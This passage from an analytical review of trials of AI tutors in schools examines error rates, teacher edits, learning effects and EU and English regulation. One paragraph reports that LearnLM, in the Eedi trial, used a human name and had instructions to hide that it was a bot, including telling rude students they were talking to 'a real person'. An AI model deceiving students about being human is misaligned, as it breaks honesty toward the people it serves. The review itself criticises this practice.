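- calling option D "Certain" when it said "Impossible"
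- giving option C as 0.3 when it was 0.5.

In at least the last two, LearnLM misreported something in the exercise the student was working on. Models in the mistake remediation study often made the same kind of error by miscopying numbers.

Even 0.14% adds up over a class. If 30 students each receive 20 messages in a lesson, the expected number of errors is

30 × 20 × 5/3,617 ≈ 0.8

If the errors are independent, slightly more than half of such lessons would contain at least one. The rate is also uncertain because it is estimated from only five errors. Given random variation alone, that count is compatible with anything from about 0.3 to 1.9 errors per lesson.

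The larger problem is that, after the trial, teachers reviewed only the 926 drafts that a supervisor had edited or replaced. They found the five errors in those drafts. They did not review the 2,691 drafts that supervisors had approved unchanged, so any error in the approved drafts reached the student and was not counted. The report nevertheless divides the five errors by all 3,617 drafts and describes the result as an audit of everything LearnLM wrote.

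The true rate is therefore probably at least 0.14%, but nobody knows how much higher. If supervisors caught only half of the errors, it would be 0.28%, or about 1.7 errors per lesson. The supervisors were experienced teachers checking short messages, so they may well have caught nearly all the errors. But they also had to keep conversations moving, and the mathematicians who rated GPT-4's explanations for ASSISTments admitted that they hadn't checked every step. Marking a random sample of the approved drafts would have given a better count.

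The low rate also depends on how little LearnLM had to say. It was instructed to write short messages, usually one line, and to ask one question at a time. A message such as "What's 2x − 10x?" contains almost nothing that could be false. The platform also gave LearnLM the question, the correct explanation and the misconception behind the student's chosen option, so it didn't have to diagnose the misconception itself. A chatbot that explains photosynthesis in four paragraphs, or works from a photograph of a worksheet, has many more chances to make a mistake.

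### What the supervising teachers changed

Supervisors sent 74.4% of the drafts unchanged and changed only one or two characters in another 2.0%, often to remove an emoji. The typical edit was 59 characters long. The researchers and teachers later classified the main reason for each edit, with help from another AI model.

| Main reason for the edit | Share of edits | Approximate number of drafts |
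|---|---|---|
| Pacing, usually to let a student move on | 44.3% | 410 |
| Factual or contextual clarity | 33.6% | 311 |
| Tone or persona | 19.5% | 181 |

All five teachers the researchers interviewed mentioned problems with pacing. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a student had found the answer. One teacher described students getting frustrated until they "lost complete interest in the question", and then she overrode LearnLM's draft. Tone often depended on knowing the student. A teacher could greet someone she had helped twice before, but LearnLM had no record of earlier chats.

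The report's main text gives pacing and tone as the two main reasons for edits, although clarity accounted for many more edits than tone. Most clarity edits probably didn't correct a false statement. In one example, LearnLM's question was what subtracting 0 from 20 "tells you in this context", and the teacher instead asked how many students were in the class. The original question wasn't wrong, but a struggling student might not have understood it. A count of factual errors leaves out problems like this, and there were about 60 clarity edits for every recorded error.

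These edits are the main reason the trial can't show how well LearnLM would work without a supervisor. No student in the trial used it that way. A typical chat had about eight turns, and teachers changed about a quarter of the drafts. If the edits were spread at random, fewer than one chat in ten would have had no edits. Each edit also affected later drafts, because LearnLM was replying to a conversation that a teacher had kept on course. Without the edits, a student told to explain an answer yet again might have left, and an error in one message might have led to others. The 76.4% figure therefore doesn't mean that an unsupervised LearnLM would succeed in 76.4% of chats.

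Students may also have worked harder because they thought they were talking to a teacher. Before the trial, the researchers told students that tutors might use AI support. But in the chats, LearnLM used a human name and had instructions not to reveal that it was a bot. These included a suggestion to tell rude students that they were speaking to "a real person". A school probably couldn't, and shouldn't, present an unsupervised chatbot as a person.

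Supervision also accounts for most of the cost. After the trial, Eedi's tutors ran a small simulation in which colleagues played the students. With LearnLM's drafts, a tutor could handle 3.5 chats at once instead of 2.3, but each chat took 5.1 minutes instead of 3.9. The researchers estimated that the cost of a chat fell from £1.00 to £0.86. Less than half a penny of that was for the AI, and the rest was for the tutor's time. To make the product much cheaper, a company would therefore have to remove the supervisor, whom the trial relied on as a safeguard.

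The trial is better evidence for giving teachers an AI assistant. A 2025 trial by Rose Wang and colleagues, summarised in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), had a similar result. When human tutors received suggestions from a language model as they worked, their students were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the least experienced tutors benefited most. Oreopoulos and Low also point out that such trials begin once a tutoring conversation is under way. In the LearnLM trial, a wrong answer opened the chat automatically, so the trial can't show how many students would have asked for help.

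### Feedback that people check in advance

Another way to control what students read is to write the explanations in advance and check them before release. Pardos and Bhandari did this with the ChatGPT hints whose error rates they had measured. They randomly assigned 274 participants to receive hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints. The difference between the ChatGPT and human-tutor groups was not significant, so the trial doesn't show that ChatGPT's hints were better than the human ones.

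Researchers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts have since tested the idea on a much larger scale with ASSISTments, the homework platform. Worden and Heffernan (2026), in *Scaling, Demonstrating and Personalizing*, summarise trials with students in grades 6 to 8. The material went through three stages before students saw it:

1. Former teachers and curriculum designers helped to write and revise the instructions for the model.
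2. A language model judged the explanations and feedback that came out.
3. People reviewed a limited part of the material.

ASSISTments stored the results and chose at random whether a student received AI-written material, teacher-written material or nothing. Students could report a bad explanation by clicking a button next to it.

In one trial, students who received AI-written feedback on a wrong answer were 16% more likely to correct it than students who received none, and 7% more likely to get the next problem right. These seem to be relative increases, so if 60% of students would have got the next problem right without feedback, about 64% would with it. The benefit was larger for students who knew less, which is encouraging because they are the least able to spot a mistake in an explanation.

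There was no reliable difference in what students learned from AI-written and teacher-written material. With tens of thousands of students, a large difference would probably have appeared, though a small one could still exist. At about five cents per piece, AI-written material is also cheap enough to cover problems for which no teacher has written anything. For many students, it is therefore also realistic to compare AI-written material with no material at all.

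This is fairly strong evidence for checked explanations, but it doesn't show that the same model would do as well in a live conversation, where each reply is new. A stored explanation is the same for every student, so one review protects all of them, and one report can lead to a correction. The human review was limited, so some errors may have reached students. In the trials, the material helped on average despite any errors, but a few bad explanations could easily go unnoticed in that average.

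The Worcester researchers got less consistent results when they moved to live feedback. They recruited 11 teachers with 322 students, who typed short answers to open questions and got immediate AI feedback. Each student received different kinds of feedback at different times. GPT-4o wrote three kinds (short, long and encouraging), and a model trained on teachers' comments wrote a fourth. Only the encouraging feedback helped consistently, both on the next problem and somewhat later. The other kinds helped very little or did harm, which Worden and Heffernan attribute to giving away too much.

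The two sets of trials used different kinds of questions, so the live setting may not explain the difference. But the result fits what happened in Turkey, where a chatbot that readily gave answers left students worse off. It also suggests that the best feedback may depend on the mistake. Worden and Heffernan give the example of a bakery that used 560 kg of sugar last month and 30% more this month. A student who answers 168 has calculated the increase correctly but forgotten to add it. A student who answers 590 has added 30 kg and may not understand percentages at all. Worden and Heffernan expect a reminder to reread the question to help the first student and a fuller explanation to help the second, and they are now testing this with six styles of feedback.

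A longer trial of live feedback is also under way. ASSISTments planned to switch the feedback on for half of about 500 teachers for the whole 2026–27 school year. The trial should show whether students come to rely on the feedback, stop reading it or keep benefiting from it.

### The same chatbot with a different order of practice

Chung and colleagues varied how practice problems were ordered rather than how the chatbot replied. Working with the Taipei city government, they ran a five-month Python course at ten high schools in the first half of 2025. All students had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which was instructed to withhold answers until a student had made a real effort. Half of the students worked through practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, software chose the difficulty of each new problem.

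The software extends the knowledge tracing described earlier. The classic version records only whether an answer is right and whether a skill is mastered. That works badly for programming, where a missing bracket makes most first attempts fail, so the software might conclude that nobody ever learns anything. Chung and colleagues instead estimated three things about each student: how well they started, how good they could become on that part of the course, and how fast they were learning. The software then repeated four steps:

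1. A language model read the student's code and chat. It counted serious attempts, ignoring edits that only changed the spacing, and judged whether the student was trying to understand or just asking for the answer.
2. The software compared this with many possible descriptions of the student and gave more weight to those that had predicted it well.
3. It simulated different sequences of easier and harder problems for a student of that kind.
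4. It gave the student the first problem from the best sequence, then started again.

The second step uses Bayes' rule. Suppose the software initially assigns equal probability to a student being a fast or a slow learner. Also suppose that a fast learner has a 10% chance of needing five serious attempts and a slow learner has a 40% chance. If the student needs five, the probability that they are a slow learner rises to (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.8.

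At the end of the course, students took a written exam in person without digital devices, and outside graders marked it. Students with the adaptive order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.28), enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 56th percentile. Beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing.

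The exam is one of the best outcome measures in any of these trials, since students couldn't use a chatbot and some of the material had been taught months earlier. The result still needs some caution, because the analysis covers only 770 of the 1,047 students who took part. The others had dropped out, broken the rules or followed a version of the course that wasn't comparable. Losses were similar in both groups, which makes serious bias less likely. Students could also use the certificate in college applications, so they had more reason to persist than most students using a homework chatbot.

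Chung and colleagues write that the gain equals as much as six to nine months of schooling, dividing the effect of 0.15 standard deviations by the 0.2 to 0.3 that students in strong school systems gain in a year. The effect is worthwhile without this conversion, and the benchmark covers general learning, so it may not suit an exam that closely matches a five-month course.

Better-chosen problems may not have been the direct cause either. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but students with the adaptive order spent more time on the platform and made more attempts, which seems to account for nearly all of the gain. According to the paper, the gain required no extra instruction time. This is true of lessons, but the students spent more of their own time. Since the researchers didn't randomly assign time on the platform, differences in motivation may also explain part of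 the link between time and learning.

The trial's main limitation as evidence on the reliability of LLM tutors is that every student had the chatbot. The trial shows that an adaptive order improved a course that already included a chatbot, but not whether students would have learned more or less without the chatbot, or how often its explanations were right. Nobody reviewed the chatbot's replies in the way they reviewed the practice problems, which GPT-4o had drafted from the course material. A program tested each problem's solution, a second model repaired the solutions that failed, and a teaching assistant reviewed the problem before students saw it.

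### A test one week later

In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) compared an AI tutor that had no human supervisor with the same software without AI, then tested students again a week later. The table shows how this trial differs from the others.

| Trial | What the AI group was compared with | Check on a reply before the student saw it | Latest test of learning |
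|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Notes and a textbook | None | Same session |
| LearnLM and Eedi | Teachers without AI drafts, or written hints | A teacher approved every message | Next topic, same day |
| Worden and Heffernan, stored feedback | Teacher-written feedback, or none | A model and some human review | Next problem |
| Chung and colleagues | The same chatbot with a fixed order of practice | None | End of a five-month course |
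| Oreopoulos and colleagues | The same software without AI | Other AI components | One week later |

The trial took place in March and April 2026 in Hamilton County, Tennessee, with more than 6,000 students in grades 6 to 8. Researchers from the universities of Toronto and Pennsylvania built a practice platform called NUMI for the trial, and students used it for one class period. All students had videos, exercises and worked solutions. Half also had an AI tutor, which offered a hint about the first step and, after a wrong answer, led the student through the solution with short questions. Students didn't have to ask for this walkthrough, whereas in the two-year Khanmigo trial in the same district they mostly had to start the conversation themselves.

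Several AI components replaced a human supervisor. One screened students' messages for signs of a crisis, off-topic remarks and requests for answers. Another scored each draft reply for correctness, formatting and usefulness, and a third rewrote weak drafts. Automated supervision costs less than a teacher and works for thousands of students at once, but models can miss each other's mistakes, and the trial's outcomes don't include the number of errors that reached students.

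The researchers also randomly required half of the students to get three questions in a row right before moving on. They reasoned that students who can skip a question after a mistake have little reason to use a tutor. For students under this rule, the results on the first exercise were:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Next answer correct after a mistake | 32% | 40% |
| Attempts needed to reach the next correct answer | 3.2 | 2.2 |
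| Minutes needed to reach the next correct answer | 5.3 | 8.2 |
| Question on the practised topic correct a week later | 37.0% | 40.2% |
| Question on an unpractised topic correct a week later | 33.9% | 34.1% |

The AI tutor clearly helped students to recover from mistakes, but it took time. Under the three-in-a-row rule, students with AI completed about seven questions in the first exercise, compared with ten for those without it, so fewer reached the later material. The first three rows cover only moments after a mistake, and students with AI made fewer mistakes, so the two groups in those rows may have differed slightly.

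A week later, the advantage on the practised topic was about 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 6.5 (p = 0.065). This is modest, but among students with neither AI nor the rule, practising a topic raised the score on the matching question by only about 4 points. An extra 3 points from one class period would therefore be useful if it is real.

There are reasons to doubt that it is. The test had only four questions, two on each topic, and the advantage on the second practised question was smaller and not significant. Without the three-in-a-row rule, students with AI scored about 2 points lower per practised question than students without it, though this could also be chance. Oreopoulos and colleagues report that the benefit was concentrated in more difficult topics, but students without AI got 44% of the questions right on the topics labelled difficult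 and only 30% on those labelled easier, so it isn't clear that the labels measure difficulty.

Slow software may explain some of the weakness. NUMI ran slowly during the first days, which affected students with AI more because they exchanged more messages with it. The estimated benefit was somewhat larger on days without delays, but neither estimate was statistically significant on its own.

In several of these trials, the effect was much smaller on the later or more distant test. LearnLM with a teacher beat written hints by 28 points on the second try and 10 on the next topic. The Worcester feedback raised success by 16% on the current answer and 7% on the next problem. In Turkey, a large gain during practice with GPT Base turned into a loss on the later test. A tutor that helps a student with the current question may still have little effect on what the student knows later.

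The same problem appeared with the three-in-a-row rule, which involved no AI. The rule raised the share of students who got three correct answers in a row by 29 percentage points, and students practised much more. A week later, they did no better than students who could move on whenever they liked. Some had probably got three right by guessing, or forgotten the method within the week. Khan Academy accepts changes to Khanmigo largely on whether more students solve the next problem on the same skill, and this result is a good reason to test some of those students again a week later.

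## Tutors in ordinary lessons: curriculum, time and actual use

A tutor can give correct answers that don't fit the lesson. A Belgian student who asks how income tax works may get a sound explanation based on American tax brackets. A class that has just learned to solve quadratic equations by factorising may get the quadratic formula instead. Most of the trials described so far avoided this problem because the researchers tied the tutor to a set of exercises. A trial in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, compared a general chatbot with one built for the course.

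### A chatbot built for a lesson on Belgian tax

Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of AI*, randomly assigned 2,440 students, mostly aged 16 to 18, to three versions of a lesson on income tax. The students came from 120 classes in 58 schools. Classmates could end up in different groups, so differences between teachers are unlikely to explain the results. De Witte and Polanco-Jimenez (2025), in *The Tailoring Premium*, a later registry entry for the same trial, describe what each group did:

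- The ordinary group worked through the full instructions with a spreadsheet or calculator.
- The general chatbot group had shorter instructions and had to find the answers with a general-purpose AI.
- The tailored chatbot group followed a chatbot that adjusted its questions and instructions to each student's answers. It drew on the Belgian tax code and the Flemish curriculum.

The tailored chatbot therefore changed both the content and the teaching method, and the trial can't separate their effects. The general chatbot group also had less written material than the ordinary group, so if it did poorly, the missing instructions might be the reason.

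Knowledge of the Belgian tax code probably did little to raise test scores directly, though it may have made the lesson feel more relevant. In one test question, students calculate the tax a self-employed person pays on €38,000 if the rate is 25% up to €22,000 and 40% on the next €20,000. The question includes every number they need to reach the answer, €5,500 + €6,400 = €11,900. None of the other questions printed in the paper seems to require knowledge of Belgian tax rates either.

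Only 617 students (25.3%) gave complete data on the test after the lesson. The researchers treated the completion rate as a result because it differed between the groups. They measured completion by whether students finished the test, so students who worked through the lesson but skipped the test counted as not completing the lesson.

The August 2025 draft contradicts itself about these shares. Its text gives completion rates of 19.3% with ordinary materials, 23.8% with the general chatbot and 33.5% with the tailored one, but also says that the general chatbot lowered completion by 5 percentage points. The text almost certainly swaps the first two rates. The draft's statistical results give 23.8% as the rate with ordinary materials, and unadjusted differences of −4.5 points for the general chatbot and +9.7 for the tailored one, which produce rates of 19.3% and 33.5%.

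The draft also gives two figures for how much offering the tailored chatbot raised test scores, 0.06 standard deviations in the abstract and 0.036 in the main results. The 0.036 figure is the intention-to-treat effect, and the 0.06 figure matches a separate estimate for students who completed the lesson.

Even 0.036 depends heavily on an assumption about the missing students. The researchers gave everyone without a final test score a gain of zero. Suppose that every student who finished gained 0.37 standard deviations, whichever version they used. The tailored chatbot would then appear to raise the average by

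0.097 × 0.37 ≈ 0.036

simply because 9.7% more of the group reached the test. Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte call the assumption conservative, but it isn't necessarily conservative about the difference between groups. The ordinary group had more missing students, so if those students learned something before they stopped, the assumption hides more learning in that group and exaggerates the tailored chatbot's advantage. A second method, which doesn't fill in missing scores, puts the effect between 0.01 and 0.11. That supports a small benefit, provided that the tailored chatbot never put off a student who would have finished with ordinary materials.

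The draft reports that the tailored chatbot raised scores two months later by 0.36 standard deviations among "compliers", meaning students who finished only because they got that version. But the analysis covers 141 students who had apparently all finished their lesson. If so, completing the tailored version is the same as being assigned to it, and the method simply compares students who finished one version with students who finished another. The draft itself warns against that comparison, noting that a naive estimate of this kind gives nearly 0.4, while more credible estimates are close to zero. There is therefore no good evidence that the tailored chatbot helped students remember more.

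The later registry entry reports different results for the same 2,440 students.

| | August 2025 draft | November 2025 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Completion with the tailored chatbot, compared with ordinary materials | +9.7 points | +13.2 points |
| Effect of offering the tailored chatbot on the immediate test | 0.036 (or 0.06) standard deviations | 0.126 standard deviations |
| Claimed effect on compliers' scores two months later | 0.36 standard deviations | 0.309 standard deviations |
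| General chatbot | Completion 5 points lower, no effect on the test | Learning no different from ordinary materials |

The entry doesn't explain why the effect on the test more than tripled, or repeat the claim that the general chatbot drove students away. The AEA RCT Registry (2025), where economists record their trials in advance, shows that the researchers had planned for about 4,000 students and expected both chatbots to beat ordinary lessons. They listed test performance, motivation, experience of the lesson and self-confidence as main outcomes, but not completion.

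Both versions report that more students finished with the tailored chatbot, which is probably true, but the size of the learning gain is much less certain. The draft also goes too far in calling curriculum integration "the critical ingredient", because the chatbot adapted to each answer, and that could have kept students going. A teacher who only adds local tax rules to a general chatbot's instructions would be copying the curriculum integration but not the adaptation that the trial tested alongside it.

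### Different teaching styles for different subjects

A tutor that covers all of a student's subjects may also need to teach French differently from physics. Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prompt*, tested this on a Dutch tutoring platform for high-school students. The platform's existing tutor used one system prompt written by teaching experts. The researchers added a program that chose among 20 prompts according to the subject and topic. Some told the tutor to guide the student in small steps, for example, while others had the student and tutor swap roles.

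They first trained the program on simulated students. A language model scored each conversation by checking 14 features, such as whether the student showed understanding. The program averaged 0.694, compared with 0.647 for the existing prompt, a statistically significant difference. However, the results give little reason to think subjects need very different styles. In 9 of the 13 subjects, the program chose a prompt that scored within 0.01 of the best one, and in most subjects it settled on the same analytical style.

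In March and April 2026 the researchers tested the program with real students, using 656 conversations from 359 of them. The advantage disappeared. The program scored 0.565 on average and the existing prompt scored 0.569. The researchers also measured how often students went on to do a practice exercise the same day.

| How the tutor's prompt was chosen | Conversations followed by practice |
|---|---|
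| Always the existing prompt | 19.6% |
| The program's first choice | 19.1% |
| A random draw that favoured the program's preferred prompts | 28.1% |

The difference in the last figure was not statistically significant, though it looks promising. The figure is based on few conversations because the program drew prompts at random only about a fifth of the time.

The one significant result was that, among conversations with at least five turns, those run by the program were about three turns shorter. The researchers interpret this as more efficient teaching, but students might also have given up sooner. The comparison is also less reliable because it selects conversations by length, and the choice of prompt could affect which ones reach five turns.

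Roughly four out of five conversations with the existing tutor led to no practice that day, even though students had opened the tutor themselves and the researchers had excluded conversations with only one turn. Some students may have got what they needed for their homework, so skipping the exercise isn't always a bad sign. But a student who reads a good explanation and never tries a problem can't tell whether they understood it.

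### Two years with Khanmigo in Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low ran the longest trial of an LLM tutor in ordinary schools so far, in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, between 2024 and 2026. The district gives students who are behind in mathematics a daily session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades kept their usual mix of teaching, worksheets and practice software, without an AI tutor.

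Khan Academy imported each student's latest score on MAP, a test the district gives three times a year, and used it to choose exercises meant to match the student's level. Teachers could adjust the choice. Khanmigo was set to give hints and questions instead of answers.

The sessions were timetabled for two to three hours a week, but students assigned to the programme practised for an average of only 30 minutes a week. This average includes students who had caught up and left the sessions. Those still attending practised for 45 minutes a week in the second year. Assemblies, tests, trips and absences took up much of the remaining time.

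A tutor that asks many questions can be hard to fit into half an hour a week. In the one-lesson trial in the same district, Oreopoulos and colleagues found that an AI tutor increased the time students spent on each question where they got help. If working through a mistake took eight minutes, for example, a student would get through fewer than four a week.

The programme raised scores on the MAP test by about 1.3 national percentile ranks per term. Over a school year, the effects were:

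| | Effect of assignment, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| First year | 0.02, not statistically significant |
| Second year | 0.08 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.00 to 0.16) |
| Both years combined | 0.06, narrowly missing significance |

Students practised more in the second year, which may explain the larger effect, but the difference between the years could also be due to chance. The exercises were matched to students' MAP scores, so the gains might be smaller on a test with no link to Khan Academy. The researchers plan to add results from Tennessee's state test.

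News about the trial often features a larger number. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan calls 0.14 standard deviations "the number I want to anchor on". This is the estimated effect on students who took part for the whole second year. That year, students in the assigned grades were in the sessions only 61% of the time, because many had caught up and left. Dividing the unrounded effect of assignment by that share gives 0.084 / 0.61 ≈ 0.14. The calculation assumes that students stop benefiting as soon as they leave. If they keep some of the benefit, 0.14 is too high.

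Neither number measures what Khanmigo added, because the assigned grades also got Khan Academy's exercises, videos and placement system. Separate research on Khan Academy without Khanmigo estimated a gain of about 0.005 standard deviations per hour of practice, and 0.009 in the most productive classes. The Tennessee programme produced about 0.007 per hour, so Oreopoulos and Low conclude that practice alone could account for the whole gain. That is the most likely explanation, but the earlier research wasn't a randomised trial and can't rule out a small contribution from the tutor.

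Within the programme, students who mastered more skills improved more, while the number of chats made no difference once the researchers took mastery into account. The result for chats is weaker evidence against Khanmigo than it seems. If chats help students master skills, holding mastery constant removes that benefit from the estimate. Students may also chat more when they are struggling, which would make the tutor look less useful than it is.

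### What students sent to the tutor

The best reason to doubt that Khanmigo had much effect is that students rarely used it. Oreopoulos and Low matched messages to exercise records for 563 students in the second year. Of these students, 96% sent Khanmigo at least one message, but the median student messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Even these figures count clicks on ready-made prompts as messages and leave out students who never activated their accounts.

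When students did write after a mistake, they typically sent three messages in the conversation. The researchers sorted all the messages students sent during exercises, partly using a language model.

| Kind of message | Share |
|---|---|
| A short answer to Khanmigo's question, with no explanation | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt, such as one asking for help | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
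| A minimal reply such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

Only about one message in seven contained the kind of thinking that tutoring should bring out. The true share of useful exchanges may be higher, because Khanmigo asks a lot of questions and a student who replies "48" may have thought hard to get there. In one exchange, which the researchers paraphrased for privacy, a student gives short replies about the sides of two rectangles while working steadily towards the area of a shape. Off-topic messages and attempts to get the answers together made up less than a quarter of messages, although Chalkbeat described many students as sending them.

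The results apply most directly to students who are behind in mathematics. Other students might use a tutor more, but there is little good evidence on them. Scientific Frontline's *Researchers Explore How AI Could Shape the Future of Student Learning* (2025) describes a Johns Hopkins University pilot that used a chatbot as a "co-tutor" in an online programme for academically advanced students. The pilot had 22 participants, far too few to show whether stronger students benefit more from such a tutor.

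### Why so few students asked for help

Sal Khan has acknowledged that the first version of Khanmigo made little difference to many students. "For a lot of students, it was a non-event," he told Chalkbeat in an interview that appeared in the Miami Herald as *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. He compared it to sitting at the back of a classroom and waiting for students to ask for help. In a later note, Khan objected to people concluding from his comments that AI tutoring had failed, and said he had been talking about the version launched three years earlier.

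Low take-up isn't limited to Khanmigo. Susanna Loeb, who directs a tutoring research centre at Stanford University, told LA School Report that researchers' "biggest finding is that the take-up is very low".

Oreopoulos and Low attribute the low use mostly to students' motivation. Asking for help takes effort now, while the benefit of understanding one more mistake is small and comes later. They place less blame on the tutor than on a lack of interest in learning. Some students probably avoided the effort, but others had sensible reasons not to ask. They were in small groups with a teacher, who could answer faster than a chatbot, and many mistakes are slips that a student can fix alone.

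The design of the exercises may also have discouraged students. In another paraphrased exchange, a student wants the answer because the question has already been marked wrong and redoing it seems pointless. That is reasonable if a corrected answer earns no credit. A teacher or software company could give credit for corrections without changing the language model.

Making the tutor easier to open doesn't seem to be enough to get students to use it more. Students had to click an icon to open Khanmigo until 29 January 2026, when Khan Academy made it open automatically shortly after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it, including after mistakes. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else could have reduced use at the same time, but the extra click was probably not the main obstacle.

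Khan Academy has since developed a redesigned version that starts Khanmigo automatically during practice, and it planned to give this version to all its partner districts in summer 2026. According to Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open*, the tutor now also receives information about which skills a student has mastered, so it can suggest going back to an earlier topic. The company says some of the changes are working well and others still need improvement.

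Some evidence supports this approach. The automatic walkthroughs in the one-lesson Tennessee trial helped students recover from mistakes, and students in the Taipei programming course practised more when software chose their exercises. AEI's *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder, Not Easier* adds that students at lower-ranked Taipei schools gained more than those at elite ones. However, with automatic help, a student who would have found their own slip in ten seconds may have to sit through several questions about it. Teachers also corrected pacing more often than anything else in LearnLM's drafts.

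### What is left for the teacher

Companies often point out that teachers can read students' conversations with a tutor. Whether teachers have time to do so depends on how much students use the tutor. The 563 students in Tennessee sent about 90,000 messages over the school year, or between four and five each per week. If Khanmigo replied once to each message, a teacher with a group of six would have about 27 replies to check every week, which would take less than five minutes at ten seconds per reply.

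Teachers have much more to read if the tutor gets students to talk. If students had a conversation of average length, six or seven messages, in every exercise session where they made a mistake, each would send about 18 messages a week. A teacher with a class of 30 would then have more than 500 replies to read each week, which would take an hour and a half at ten seconds each. Ten seconds is barely enough to notice a wrong number, let alone judge whether the tutor has understood the student's mistake.

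A teacher of a full class would therefore have to read a sample of the conversations. The most useful ones to check are probably those in which the student disagreed with the tutor or still got the question wrong afterwards. Dashboards like the one in the Tennessee trial show which skills a student has mastered. They can help a teacher find students who are stuck, but are less useful for finding students who have accepted a false explanation and moved on.

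FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* describes a randomised trial in which some teachers were given an AI assistant. Their students felt less motivated to learn, and students of teachers who were already weaker also scored lower on final exams. This is almost the opposite of the trial in which the least experienced human tutors gained most from an AI's suggestions. Those tutors received suggestions while talking with a student, whereas a general assistant can take over a teacher's planning and feedback. This may explain the different results, but the trials also differed in other ways.

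### Rules for products used in schools

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk. In education, these are systems used to decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive, or detect cheating in tests. A tutor that only explains photosynthesis when a student asks does none of these things, so it probably isn't classed as high-risk.

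The answer is less clear for a tutor that adapts to the student. The Act's entry on learning outcomes includes cases where the results are used to steer a student's learning. Estimating which skills a student has mastered and then choosing the next exercise helps a tutor fit a class better, but it could also make the tutor high-risk, and so subject to stricter rules, even if the tutor never grades students or places them in classes. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people, and a running record of a student's strengths and weaknesses may well count as profiling.

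Suppliers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and state how accurate the system is. The accuracy figure could help schools, but only if suppliers explain what they measured, because a tutor that gets 99% of final answers right might still misdiagnose many of its students' mistakes. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

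Other rules in the Act apply whether or not a system is classed as high-risk. Suppliers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A product that used a human name and hid that it was a bot, as LearnLM did in its British trial, would be hard to reconcile with this rule. The Act also bans systems that infer students' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons, so European schools could not use a tutor that detects boredom through a webcam.

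In England, the Department for Education's first product safety standards for generative AI in schools, published in January 2025, mainly covered harmful content, monitoring, security, privacy, testing and governance. A revision in January 2026 added sections on students' cognitive and emotional development, mental health and manipulation. The section on cognitive development is the most relevant to tutoring because it addresses the risk that students let the AI do their thinking. But a product can filter harmful content, protect students' data and hold back answers while teaching a false rule about fractions. Before adopting a tutor, a school would still need to test it on its own syllabus, including the diagrams, local history and typical mistakes that its students will bring.
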